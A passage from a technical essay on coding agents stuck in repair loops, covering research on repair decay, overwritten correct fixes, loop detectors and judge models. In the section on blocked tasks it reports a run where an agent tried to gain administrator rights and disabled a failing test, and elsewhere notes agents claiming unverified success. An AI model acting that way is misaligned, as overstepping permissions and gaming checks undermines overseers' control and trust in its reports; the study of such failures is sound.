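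An agent can also use the record of an error to see what still needs fixing. If someone deleted the billing conversation but kept the edited files, the agent would find half a dozen special cases with no explanation of where they came from. This is a reason to restore files and context together, as some systems that let agents rewind do.

### Early assumptions that persist

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing a Python function, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, the average score fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces, and reasoning models were not protected from the drop.

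Splitting the instructions lost little information, since models that received all the pieces at once as a list scored 95% as well as they did with the original text. The trouble came from answering too early. A model would guess the missing details, write a complete solution, and then rely on it when the user's next message contradicted it.

The two reasoning models' scores fell as much as the others'. On the Python task, OpenAI's o3 fell from 86.4% to 53.0% and DeepSeek-R1 from 99.4% to 70.9%. Their answers were about a third longer than those of the other models, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions. These results don't necessarily contradict the result from the running totals. In that task, the model has all the information it needs from the start and can do each turn separately. In the split conversations, it has to detect that one of its assumptions is false, which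 is closer to what an agent with a wrong diagnosis has to do.

Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating all the requirements at the end of the conversation. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%. Given the same list of requirements in a new conversation, GPT-4o scored 90.9%, so the old conversation, with its wrong answers, seems to have lowered the score by about 14 points. This is good evidence for starting again, at least with GPT-4o.

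The models in this experiment had no tools for running their code, whereas a coding agent may see a failing test that exposes its assumption. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even frontier models do worse in multi-turn conversations, but they trained small models to recover 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance, so the weakness is unlikely to be permanent.

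Early misjudgements also tend to have later consequences in agents' runs. In the failures that Rahman and colleagues examined, faulty reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as a bad command or edit, accounted for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. An agent that repairs only the bad edits may leave their cause untouched.

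### Repair decay and fresh starts

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly repair loses its power. They gave 18 models HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and let each model try to fix its failed programs up to five times. For most models, the effect of successive attempts fitted an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

Here E₀ is the initial effectiveness, t is the number of repair attempts and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts, which was about 0.7 attempts for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and two for Codestral. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

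The curve could fall even if the models didn't get worse at debugging. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent starts 1,000 runs and has the right diagnosis in half of them. Each attempt has a 40% chance of working if the diagnosis is right and no chance if it is wrong, and the agent never changes its diagnosis.

| Failed attempts so far | Unsolved runs with the right diagnosis | Unsolved runs with a wrong diagnosis | Chance that the next attempt works |
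|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 500 | 15% |
| 2 | 180 | 500 | 11% |
| 3 | 108 | 500 | 7% |
| 5 | 39 | 500 | 3% |

The first attempt solves 200 of the 1,000 runs, or 20%. After three failures, 608 runs remain unsolved, and only 108 have the right diagnosis. The next attempt solves 40% of those 108, which is about 43 runs, or 7% of the 608. After five failures, the next attempt has about a 3% chance of success. The agent is still as good at repair as it was at the start, but each failure makes it more likely that the run has the wrong diagnosis and can't succeed.

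If each attempt instead had an independent 20% chance of success, the agent would succeed within six attempts 74% of the time and within ten attempts 89% of the time. With the fixed diagnosis, it succeeds within six attempts 48% of the time, and its chance of success never exceeds 50%, however many attempts it makes. More attempts keep helping only if a new attempt can differ from the old ones in whatever made them fail.

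A fresh start lets the agent diagnose the bug again. If the agent in the example starts again after three failures and has another 50% chance of diagnosing the bug correctly, it fixes the bug within six attempts 63% of the time instead of 48%. Adnan and Kuhn tested fresh starts by clearing the conversation at a point chosen from each model's decay curve and giving the model only the original problem. They kept the total at six attempts, so extra attempts could not explain any gain.

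All nine models in the comparison did better with at least one of two restart points. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72.6% to 82.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. With the earlier restart point, two models each solved one fewer problem than without a restart. The comparison is stronger evidence than the decay curve, because the difficulty of the remaining problems can't explain why a restart beats another repair. But most of the models were small and are now old, and the problems are much simpler than a real project. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all of them in about two attempts, which left no decay to measure.

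The example also assumes that the agent's second diagnosis is independent of its first, which is often too optimistic. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents they studied solved, even though each task needed only a small change to one file. In all 12, the best-performing agents found the right file, but in ten they misjudged where to change the code or how much of it to change.

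One of these bugs was in the plotting library Matplotlib. On some screens, saving and reloading a figure doubled its resolution each time, from 200 to 400 and then to 800. A three-line change to the code that saves figures would have fixed it, but the best agent edited four files in the code that displays them. If every agent reaches the same wrong explanation, restarting will probably lead back to it, so the agent needs new information.

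A complete restart also throws away what the agent has learned. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) followed agents that had repaired a mistake and then met the same task again. With plain retrying, 52.4% of the repairs still held at the second encounter and 42.9% through the third. When the agents kept a lesson from each repair, the figures were 76.9% and 67.3%. These results and the benefit of the truthful note in the grid experiment suggest that an agent starting again should get a short account of what failed and why, without the whole conversation.

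### Requirements that no repair can satisfy

Sometimes repairs fail because the requirements contradict each other. Suppose one test in the billing project passes the text "04/03" to the shared function and expects 4 March, while another passes the same text and expects 3 April. No version of the function can pass both. An agent that deals with one failing test at a time will switch the date order back and forth, each fix undoing the last. Returning to yesterday's code won't end the loop. Someone has to change a test or let each caller specify its date order.

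*SpecGuard* (2026) calls a task conflicted if no program can satisfy both its description and its tests. It tries to detect such conflicts before the agent starts work, by translating the description and the tests separately into formal rules and checking whether they contradict each other. The method covers only rules about inputs and outputs, and it may return no verdict.

An agent can also state a conflict in its reasoning and then act as though it were settled, a pattern defined in *Strained Coherence* (2026). In the billing program, the agent might write that payroll needs dates with the month first, then put the day first because the latest complaint was about invoices.

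Researchers use impossible tasks to study what agents do instead of reporting the problem. In *Under Pressure* (2026), for example, small models had to find the largest number in a list of any length, in a fixed time and without a loop. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that any reported success on such a task must come from an unintended shortcut.

The largest recent test of newer models used blocked tasks rather than contradictory ones. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable repair tasks and introduced faults into the environment, such as a read-only disk or a missing software package. They tested eight models in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. For each fault, they defined in advance what an agent would have to see to know that it needed outside help.

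When the agents needed outside help, they saw enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% they still went on until they used up their budget. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to edit a folder that belonged to the administrator. By step 5, the system had blocked both its edit and its attempt to change the permissions. The agent kept trying to write to the folder, tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test. It stopped only when it ran out of steps.

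The agents could already submit their work marked as unverified, but adding a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. Many of these agents could evidently recognise that they were stuck, and kept going partly because their instructions didn't present stopping as a normal option. The tool did little for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. A contradiction may be harder to recognise than a locked folder because it produces no error message, so these results probably reflect the better end of agents' performance.

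Even without a contradiction, an agent can't fix a failure whose cause lies outside the code it is editing. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a system whose only feedback was whether a test passed when rerun. Some tests failed because the environment was unstable, and the system couldn't tell useful changes from useless ones. In the worst case, it produced 113 consecutive reports, each after using all 16 retries, without creating a test that could run. Another scenario stopped failing at the seventh retry only because the test case no longer existed.

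## When an agent overwrites code that was already right

A run can also fail after the agent has written the right fix, as when RepairAgent had a correct patch but submitted an empty one. The best version of the code in such a run is an intermediate one, so reverting to the original code would remove the fix along with the damage.

In *Coherence Collapse* (2026), Kim, Wang and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, looked for losses like this in 16,758 trajectories. The runs cover seven models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models of different sizes) and three scaffolds. SWE-Agent and OpenHands give the model special tools for viewing and editing files, while LiveSWEAgent offers only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python bug reports, and PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and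 TypeScript.

### Comparing a run with the reference solution

Each task comes with a reference patch, a known correct fix. On average it changes 1.4 files and 2.1 functions. Kim and colleagues measured how much of this code each agent reached at three stages: opening the files (search), viewing the functions (read) and changing the functions (edit). At each stage they calculated the agent's recall:

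recall = |G ∩ A| / |G|

G is the set of files or functions that the reference patch changes, and A is the set that the agent opened, viewed or edited. Suppose the reference fix for the billing program changes two functions, the one that reads dates and the one that exports payroll. An agent that opens both files and views both functions has a search recall of 1 and a read recall of 1. If it then edits only the date function, its edit recall is 1/2.

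Kim and colleagues assigned each failed run to the first stage where recall fell below 0.5. Runs with recall of at least 0.5 at all three stages formed a fourth group, where the agent edited the right functions but produced a wrong patch. The billing agent would belong to this group, although it edited only one of the two functions it had to change.

The fourth group made up 60–69% of the five stronger models' failures on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-Agent and OpenHands. In the SWE-Agent runs, it remained the largest group under stricter and looser cut-offs. So when the stronger models failed on these tasks, they had usually found the right code first.

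This doesn't hold on PolyBench, where only 21–34% of the same models and scaffolds' failures were in this group, because agents more often missed the right files or functions. On SWE-bench, the share was also well below 60% for the two Qwen3-Coder models in LiveSWEAgent.

### What went wrong after agents reached the right code

Kim and colleagues then used an automatic rule to sort 914 failures from the fourth group. All came from SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified, including runs with the two weaker models.

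| Type of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated edits to the right file | 266 | 29.1% |
| A nearly correct edit, later spoiled | 97 | 10.6% |
| Right place, wrong logic | 302 | 33.0% |
| Wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% |
| Incomplete fix | 72 | 7.9% |
| No edit to the right file | 16 | 1.8% |

They call the first two types "coherence collapse", in which the agent reaches the right code and then abandons or breaks it. Together, these types account for 39.7% of the 914 runs and 22.6% of all SWE-Agent failures on this benchmark.

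In one example of repeated edits, GPT-5 was asked to correct how Django, a Python framework for building websites, interprets two-digit years in web dates. It edited the right file at steps 22 and 28, both times with the wrong logic. SWE-Agent's editing tool can only replace text that it matches exactly, and GPT-5's next two edits failed because its earlier changes had removed the text it was trying to replace. It then gave up on that file and submitted a change to an unrelated one.

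The rule measures what share of the reference patch's deleted lines, and what share of its added words and symbols, appears in the agent's edits. If both shares exceed half, the run counts as a nearly correct edit that the agent later spoiled. If the overlap is low and the agent tried at least three edits to the right file, the run counts as repeated edits. Kim and colleagues say none of these repeated edits survived into the final patch, but the rule doesn't check that. The 29.1% is therefore the share of runs with many edits that didn't resemble the reference.

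The table also casts some doubt on the main result. Every agent among the 914 should have edited at least half of the right functions, yet the rule labels 161 runs "wrong function" and 16 as having no edit to the right file. "Wrong function" is partly a default label for runs that fit nowhere else, so the contradiction may be smaller than it looks. Still, either some of these labels are wrong or the 60–69% includes runs that never edited the right code.

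Small changes to the rule's thresholds shift the share of coherence collapse between 36% and 56%. One author also labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the rule's labels and agreed with them on 90% using three broad classes. In all ten disagreements, the author labelled the run as coherence collapse and the rule didn't, so the rule may undercount it. But the author used the same definitions and reference patches as the rule, so this agreement can't show that the definitions are good.

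Kim and colleagues haven't applied the classification to the other two scaffolds. On PolyBench, again with SWE-Agent, coherence collapse accounted for 32.3% of 455 such failures. They call it the largest type there too, but wrong logic is slightly more common in their figures, at 33.9%.

### A correct fix that lasted fourteen steps

The 97 runs with a nearly correct edit matter most for rollback, because they may contain a state worth returning to. Kim and colleagues compared these edits with the reference line by line. Five were identical apart from details such as spacing, 25 were close, 66 matched in part and one was different. The agent typically spoiled the edit about six steps after making it.

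One of the five identical fixes came from Qwen3-32B, also working on Django. Django's `CharField`, a text field, always added a length check, even when nobody had set a maximum. The reference patch adds a condition so that Django includes the check only when there is a maximum.

The agent made exactly this change at step 34. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same fix again but selected a larger piece of the surrounding code. Its replacement left out a line that stores the field's collation (the database's rules for sorting and comparing text), which broke `CharField`. The patch it finally submitted contained a script for reproducing the bug but no working change to Django.

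The agent may not have had to work out the fix. A ticket on Django's issue tracker proposes the same two lines of code and reports that all existing tests pass with them. SWE-bench gives agents the text of the original bug report, so if this ticket was the report, the fix was in the prompt. The run would then show little about Qwen3-32B's ability to find bugs, but it would still show an agent overwriting a correct fix that its prompt also contained.

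Kim and colleagues submitted the five identical edits to the benchmark, and all passed the full tests. This was almost certain, because the edits matched the reference patch, which passes those tests. The result mainly confirms that the researchers had reconstructed the edits properly.

The looser matches are less convincing. In one Matplotlib task, the reference patch imports a more general class and uses it in a check. GPT-5 imported the class correctly at step 48, then changed the check at step 70 but added an extra reference that made the tests fail. Kim and colleagues say that the import alone would have been enough, but the check still used the old class at step 48, so going back to that step would not have fixed the bug.

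### Whether long contexts are to blame

Perhaps agents overwrite good code because their context has grown too long to keep track of. Kim and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the number of steps in a run and each type of failure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

For repeated edits, the correlation was 0.34. Repeated edits made up 10.5% of the failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest quarter. This is weak evidence about context, because making more edits lengthens a run and the rule requires at least three attempts.

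For nearly correct edits that the agent later spoiled, the correlation was 0.001, and their share stayed at about 10–11% in every quarter. If long contexts were the main cause, one would expect the share to rise, since a longer run has a longer context and more chances to break something.

That is good evidence that long contexts aren't the only cause, but they may still contribute. The length of the whole run only roughly indicates how much text the agent had in its context when it made the bad edit. The percentages also cover only failed runs, so they can't show whether a long run is more likely than a short one to lose a correct fix.

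### How often agents lose a correct patch

Overlap with one reference patch is a poor way to count lost fixes. It includes half-finished work, as in the Matplotlib run, and it can miss a correct fix that differs from the reference. Missed fixes may be less of a problem on easier tasks. When two or more models solved the same SWE-bench task, all of them changed exactly the same functions 93.7% of the time. That comparison is impossible for tasks that no model solved.

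A more direct method is to test every version of the code. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the patch after each step and later ran every distinct version through the benchmark's tests, which the agents never saw. Most of their runs used OpenHands.

Of the runs that reached a correct patch, 1–8% ended with a wrong one. The figure was 4% for GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model than those in *Coherence Collapse*. In 61–96% of the runs, the patch stayed correct once the agent had reached it. In the other runs that ended correctly, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it.

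These percentages are not comparable with the 10.6% above, which is a share of certain failures. Cim and colleagues also give the share of tasks that two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Laguna-XS.2, solved on two benchmarks, which implies that roughly 1–8% of the models' failed runs had contained a correct patch at some point. In the SWE-Agent data, the 97 nearly correct edits make up 6% of all failures on SWE-bench Verified, and the 30 identical or close ones make up 2%. Losing a correct fix therefore seems to be a real but fairly minor cause of failure.

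### Saving edits that pass the tests

Kim and colleagues propose running the tests after each edit and saving any version that passes, so that a later edit can't overwrite it. This would have rescued all five runs with an identical fix. The remedy can therefore work, but we can't tell from five cases how often it would. Kim and colleagues put the upper limit at the 30 identical or close edits among the 97.

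Seven models attempted 500 tasks each in SWE-Agent, so rescuing 30 runs would raise the share of tasks solved by less than one percentage point. The figures from Cim and colleagues imply a gain of between about half a point and four points if the scaffold could save and submit every correct patch.

A real scaffold would have no way to confirm which patches were correct. The five rescued edits passed the benchmark's tests, but an agent at work has only the project's existing tests and any it writes itself. According to the Django ticket, the existing tests passed with the fix, but they presumably passed without it too, so they couldn't have shown that the code was right at step 34. They might well have caught the broken `CharField` at step 48, which would have been a reason to go back.

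In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the remedy in practice. They replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. One of their rules let the agent finish, then checked whether it had changed its code after the last passing test without seeing the tests pass again. If so, the rule submitted the earlier version. With Qwen3.6-27B, their main model, this gained at most 0.4 percentage points. They had first measured a gain of 1.3 points, but most of it came from a scoring error that made some final patches look empty.

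Passing tests were an unreliable signal. In about 30% of the runs where the agent's tests passed, the patch at that point failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The rule also rarely applied to Qwen3-Coder, Gemma-4 and GLM-4.7-Flash, which each had a recognisable test pass in at most 6% of their runs, partly because some of them tended to check their work with their own scripts.

Asking the agent whether to stop worked no better. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B at its first passing test whether to submit, it answered yes only 6–7% of the time, although 61–72% of the patches it kept working on were already correct.

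Stopping at the first version that passes isn't reliably better either. For Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-Agent, it lowered the share of tasks solved by 5.4 percentage points, because the agent's later work corrected 24 wrong patches and broke only 3 correct ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a simpler scaffold, it raised the share by 1.7 points. All these models are open and mostly ran without written-out reasoning, so the balance may differ for the strongest current agents. Saving a copy and letting the agent continue is safer, but the scaffold then has to choose between the versions at the end.

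Better tests would make that choice easier. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a model write tests for a fixed collection of correct and incorrect repairs. Only 26.8% of the repairs its tests accepted were correct. This rose to 41.7% after training that rewarded the model for writing tests that caught incorrect repairs. The figures depend on how many incorrect repairs the collection contains, but even after training, the tests accepted more incorrect repairs than correct ones.

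Mohsin and colleagues also used a check that needs no training. They ran each test twice, once with the patch and once without it. A test that passes both times is no evidence that the patch fixed anything, so it earned no credit. A search that used this check solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for eight separate attempts, and took about half as many steps. Some of that gain probably came from other parts of the search, such as trying different places in the code.

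Testing every edit also takes time. Kim and colleagues estimate that it could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40, and suggest using a quicker check first to decide which edits are worth testing. Saving a copy of every edit takes much less time, and lets a person look for the right version after the run has failed, either by hand or with a better test.

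## Detecting a stuck agent and stopping it

A saved copy of good code is useful only if a person or program detects that the agent has stopped making progress. The scaffold is well placed to do this because every action and result passes through it. Some scaffolds only count steps, while others use a second model to assess from the record whether the agent is stuck.

### Limits on steps and cost

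The simplest method is for the scaffold to count the agent's steps, tokens or spending and end the run when the total reaches a set limit. Prometheus, one of the scaffolds Rombaut examined, allows 30 steps in the component that handles a bug report and 150 in the one that tries to reproduce the bug. By default, the open-source agent koda-core stops after 200 rounds, while Gemini CLI has no limit on turns.

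A limit eventually ends any loop, but it can't tell a loop from a long job. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, ran Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 60 SWE-bench tasks. Failed runs on Matplotlib averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20, so a limit of about 35 might have helped there. On the documentation tool Sphinx the averages were 36 and 31, too close for any limit to separate them. (Only two Matplotlib runs and four Sphinx runs failed, so these averages are rough.)

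Li and colleagues therefore set a different budget for each repository, based on its earlier successful runs:

B = 1.25 × Q₉₀

Here Q₉₀ is the number of turns within which 90% of those successful runs finished. If Q₉₀ were 24 for the billing program, the budget would be 30. Exceeding the budget prompts a closer look but doesn't by itself end the run. Calculating the budget requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded. In the experiments, the benchmark's tests showed this, but a company would need another signal, such as whether someone merged the change.

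### Counting repeated actions

According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, OpenHands checks for five patterns by default and can halt the run when it finds one:

- The same action produces the same result four or more times.
- The same action leads to an error three or more times.
- The agent sends three or more messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress.
- Two pairs of actions and results alternate for six or more cycles.
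- The model repeatedly reports that its context is too long.

The detector ignores timestamps and identification numbers when it compares actions, but it compares the agent's written reasoning, so an agent that repeats the same command but rewords its reasoning each time might escape detection. The detector also examines only the history since the user's last message. In the billing program, every repair followed a new complaint from the user, so OpenHands would have restarted its count each time.

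How a detector counts repeated calls determines which loops it misses. koda-core flags five identical calls in a row, a threshold its developers chose to match Gemini CLI's. Any other call in between resets the count, so an ordinary cycle of reading, editing and testing never triggers it. The agent Crush, according to its source file *loop_detection.go*, flags a call that appears more than five times in the last ten steps. Neither rule catches an agent that strictly alternates between two calls, because koda-core's count keeps resetting and each call appears exactly five times in Crush's ten steps.

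OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection*, an optional feature for developers who build agents, counts repeated calls to each tool separately. A tool's count resets when its inputs change, but not when the agent calls other tools, so the feature would catch an agent alternating between two tools. It could also flag an agent that runs the same test after every edit, as a careful programmer does. Developers can exclude such calls or choose which inputs to compare.

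All these rules miss a repair loop in which the agent keeps changing its edits. OpenRouter warns that a new timestamp in each call is enough to defeat its default comparison. Failed runs seldom contain many exact repeats, so counting repeated calls probably catches only a small part of the wasted work. *Module loop_guard*, the documentation for a detector modelled on Gemini CLI's, describes Claude Code and Codex as having no loop detection, though this is an outside developer's account.

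### When repetition is legitimate

Suppose the billing program takes ten minutes to build. The agent asks for the build's status every 30 seconds and gets "still running" each time. By the fourth reply, the agent has met OpenHands' first condition, although waiting is the right thing to do.

The agent OpenClaw has a separate rule for this kind of polling. According to its documentation, *Loop detection*, the rule looks for repeated checks with no change of state. Loop detection is off by default, and *feat: add configurable tool loop detection* gives default thresholds of 10 repetitions for a warning, 20 for blocking the repeated calls and 30 for a general cut-off. A healthy slow build also shows no change for long periods, so the polling rule still needs a generous threshold. A command that returns only when the build has finished would avoid the problem.

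Agents also repeat themselves when they make the same change in many files or try out a new tool. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that its loop detection interrupted every attempt to have an agent test newly written tools, even when the agent called a different tool each time. A reply in *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes* acknowledged that Cursor's detection can trigger wrongly during long tasks with many changes.

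### Recurring errors and file states

A detector can compare the results of an agent's actions instead of the actions themselves. Li and colleagues reduce each failing output to a "failure signature", its first error line with numbers, memory addresses and file paths removed. If an agent tries five different edits and gets the same error after each, all five signatures match.

Successful debugging often looks like this too. A failure signature recurred in 45 of the 60 profiled runs, and 36 of those 45 went on to succeed. Their failure rate was 20%, barely above the 17% for all runs. Stopping at the first repeated error would have ended most of the successful runs.

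Other rules check whether files have changed. *pi loop police*, an add-on for the coding agent Pi, blocks a read when at least four of the agent's last ten reads were of files that hadn't changed since it first read them. It also blocks a search when the agent has looked for the same pattern in three places. These rules can catch aimless reading, but they don't detect bad repairs.

For the billing program, a scaffold could store a fingerprint of each file after every edit and flag any file that returns to an earlier version. This would have caught the second repair, which restored the original date order. It would have missed the later rounds, because the agent kept adding special cases and the files never returned to an earlier state. It would also flag an agent that sensibly undoes a failed experiment.

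### Patterns in the whole run

In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) measured how well broader patterns separate solved runs from unsolved ones. Their program, TraceProbe, converts each run into a sequence of standard actions, such as reading, writing and searching, and applies fixed rules to it. They ran each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with five combinations of scaffold and model, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. Of the 2,500 runs, 1,815 solved their task and 685 didn't.

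| Pattern | What triggers it | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 10 or more searches or reads in a row, with no edit or test | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Re-reading | Same file read 3 times within 10 actions, with no edit to it | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| Oscillation | At least 2 read–edit–read cycles on one file in which the edit failed or a later one overwrote it | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated search | Same search twice within 10 actions | 9.6% | 11.4% |
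| No plan | 5 or more edits before any use of a planning tool | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Unsupported claim | Final message claims success, but no check passed after the last edit | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| No final check | No test or similar check after the last edit within the final 5 actions | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| Shell instead of tools | Shell commands for reading or searching when special tools exist | 15.0% | 14.9% |
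| Switching phases | 3 or more switches between the same two kinds of work within 6 actions | 23.4% | 29.6% |
| Fruitless reading | 5 or more reads of code, with at least 4 of the files playing no part in later edits | 38.4% | 47.2% |

The last two rows depend on labels from GPT-5.4, while the others follow directly from the recorded actions.

Search loops were the most consistent warning sign, but a weak one. The percentages imply that about 1,130 runs contained a search loop and that 34% of those failed, compared with 27% of all runs. Some of that difference comes from task difficulty, since search loops appeared in 34% of runs on easy tasks and 68% on hard ones. An agent facing a hard bug has good reason to read a lot before it edits.

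Oscillation is the closest match to the billing program's loop. It appeared in only 6% of all runs, but about 40% of those runs failed. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, oscillation was more common in solved runs than in unsolved ones, while search loops were still more common in unsolved runs.

The scaffold also affects how often a pattern appears. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 solved a similar share of tasks in Claude Code and OpenCode, but the re-reading rule flagged 16.9% of its runs in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenCode. A threshold that suits one product could therefore produce too many alarms in another.

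Shu and colleagues recommend using the patterns to choose which runs to inspect, not to explain or predict individual failures. That seems right, because an agent can fail to solve a task without getting stuck. The table therefore can't show how many loops each rule would detect.

### A second model as judge

Simple rules miss a stuck agent that varies its repairs, so some scaffolds ask a second model whether the agent is making progress. Gemini CLI does this and also counts identical calls. Its source code (Google, 2025) shows that it checks for repeated sentences too. Its settings list Gemini 3 Flash for the progress check and Gemini 3 Pro for a double check.

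The model first checks for a loop at turn 40, then every 10 turns by default, with a minimum interval of 7. Until March 2026, the checks started at turn 30 and came every 3 turns. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, explains that the old version flagged legitimate work, such as adding headers to many files. The checking model didn't receive the user's request, so it couldn't identify repetitive work the user had asked for. It also wasn't instructed to compare which files the agent was editing. The new version fixes both problems, but SandyTao520 gives no figures for false alarms before or after the change.

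In TokenEconomizer, a judge examines a run only after a simple rule has flagged it. After every tool call, the rule checks for repeated failure signatures, a high density of errors or an exceeded budget. If the rule flags the run, the system sends a digest to the judge, which is the same model as the agent.

The digest contains the last 24 actions and running totals, such as the number of edits and errors. It includes commands, the names of edited files and failure signatures, but not file contents or the user's request. The judge's instructions are to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. If it decides with at least 70% confidence that the agent is stuck, the agent gets a short message describing the repetition and suggesting a different approach. If the pattern recurs and the judge again finds the agent stuck, the system ends the run.

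The system can also end a run without the judge's agreement once the run reaches 2.5 times its budget. By then, the run must have many edits, at least six error outputs, and earlier failure signatures recurring in at least 20% of the failing outputs.

The judge is probably less accurate when its input leaves out the user's request. This omission caused false alarms in Gemini CLI, and the monitor that read partial Terminal-Bench runs caught more failures when it was given the task's requirements. A judge that is given only recent commands may also classify a series of new errors as progress, even when every repair is based on the same wrong diagnosis.

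Li and colleagues tested the loop intervention by itself on 277 SWE-bench tasks, with three runs per task.

| Model in Claude Code | Change in cost | Tasks solved without it | Tasks solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | −7.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | −5.4% | 74.0% | 72.6% |

The saving is modest, and success rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. TokenEconomizer as a whole cut costs by 18.4% to 30.9%, but most of that came from removing unused tools and giving the agent short notes about each repository. The researchers also chose the system's settings in earlier runs on the same six repositories, so the savings may be smaller on others.

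The system rarely intervened. Across about 46 tasks per repository, it redirected the agent four or five times and ended one or two runs. Without intervention, about 12 tasks per repository failed. Even if every redirection had gone to a run that would have failed, most such runs were not redirected, though some of them may never have been in a loop.

In one Sphinx task, Opus 4.8 had made 11 edits to the same file in 18 turns without running a test. The judge called it stuck, and the agent got a message urging it to reread what the failing test expected. It then tested its work and finished after 31 turns. In a run without the message, the agent made 18 edits to that file and still solved the task after 42 turns, so the message may have saved time, but the agent could recover without it.

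### How often a flag is right

The reliability of a flag depends on how common stuck runs are. Suppose a detector catches 60% of stuck runs and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. For 1,000 runs, the results would be:

| Stuck runs | Stuck runs flagged | Healthy runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 35 | 84% |
| 50 | 30 | about 48 | 39% |
| 10 | 6 | about 50 | 11% |

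Suppose a detector flags 60% of stuck runs and 5% of healthy ones. If 300 of 1,000 runs are stuck, it raises 215 flags, of which 180 are right. If only 50 are stuck, it correctly flags 30 of them but also flags about 48 of the 950 healthy runs, so most of its flags are wrong. A detector that was useful with the agents of 2025 could therefore become a nuisance as agents improve and get stuck less often.

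A second check can filter out wrong flags. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms 18 of the 30 correct flags and only two or three of the wrong ones. About 88% of the confirmed flags are right, but they cover only 36% of stuck runs. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two models reading the same record are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

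More frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. If Gemini CLI's check intervals stay at their defaults, a 100-turn run now gets 7 model checks, down from 24 before the March change. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a run that wasn't stuck would have a 71% chance of at least one under the old schedule and a 30% chance under the new one.

### Responses to a flag

When a detector often flags healthy runs, its first response should do them little harm. A hint adds a few tokens, and an agent that is making progress can ignore it. *Module loop_guard* describes Gemini CLI as giving the agent a hint at the first detection and stopping the run only at the second. But a hint leaves the agent's wrong diagnosis and all its failed attempts in the context, so the agent may try another version of the same repair.

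A stronger intervention is to ask the agent for a new plan. TokenEconomizer sends the agent a message suggesting a different next step, such as checking another file or testing a new hypothesis before editing again. The model that writes the message isn't given the task or the code, so it can prompt the agent to reconsider its diagnosis but can't supply a better one. Some systems combine a review with restoring an earlier state, which also removes the bad edits.

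OpenRouter can run the next turn on a stronger model and then switch back to the cheaper one. This should help most when the stronger model immediately identifies the wrong diagnosis, since it gets only one turn. According to Rombaut, SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover can instead use a different model for each new attempt. Each attempt then starts without the history of the old one, but different models sometimes make the same mistake.

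OpenRouter can also block a repeated call and return an error that gives the reason. This works well for exact repeats, but an agent may keep trying the blocked call, so OpenRouter warns against blocking calls without also setting a condition for stopping the run.

Asking the user is the best response when the agent lacks information or authority. In the billing program, the agent could ask which date order invoices and payroll each require, and the answer would end the loop. Giving agents a way to hand over a blocked task sharply reduced the number that ran until their budget was gone. The drawback is that questions interrupt users. If 50 of 1,000 runs were stuck, the detector in the example would send users about 78 questions, 48 of them about runs that were going well.

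Halting saves the most money when the agent is really stuck, but it also does the most damage if the agent was wrongly judged to be stuck. OpenRouter reduces the damage by letting the user resume the conversation. Halting doesn't undo the agent's changes to the project's files, so in the billing program someone would still have to decide which special cases to keep.

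## What Git and built-in checkpoints save and restore

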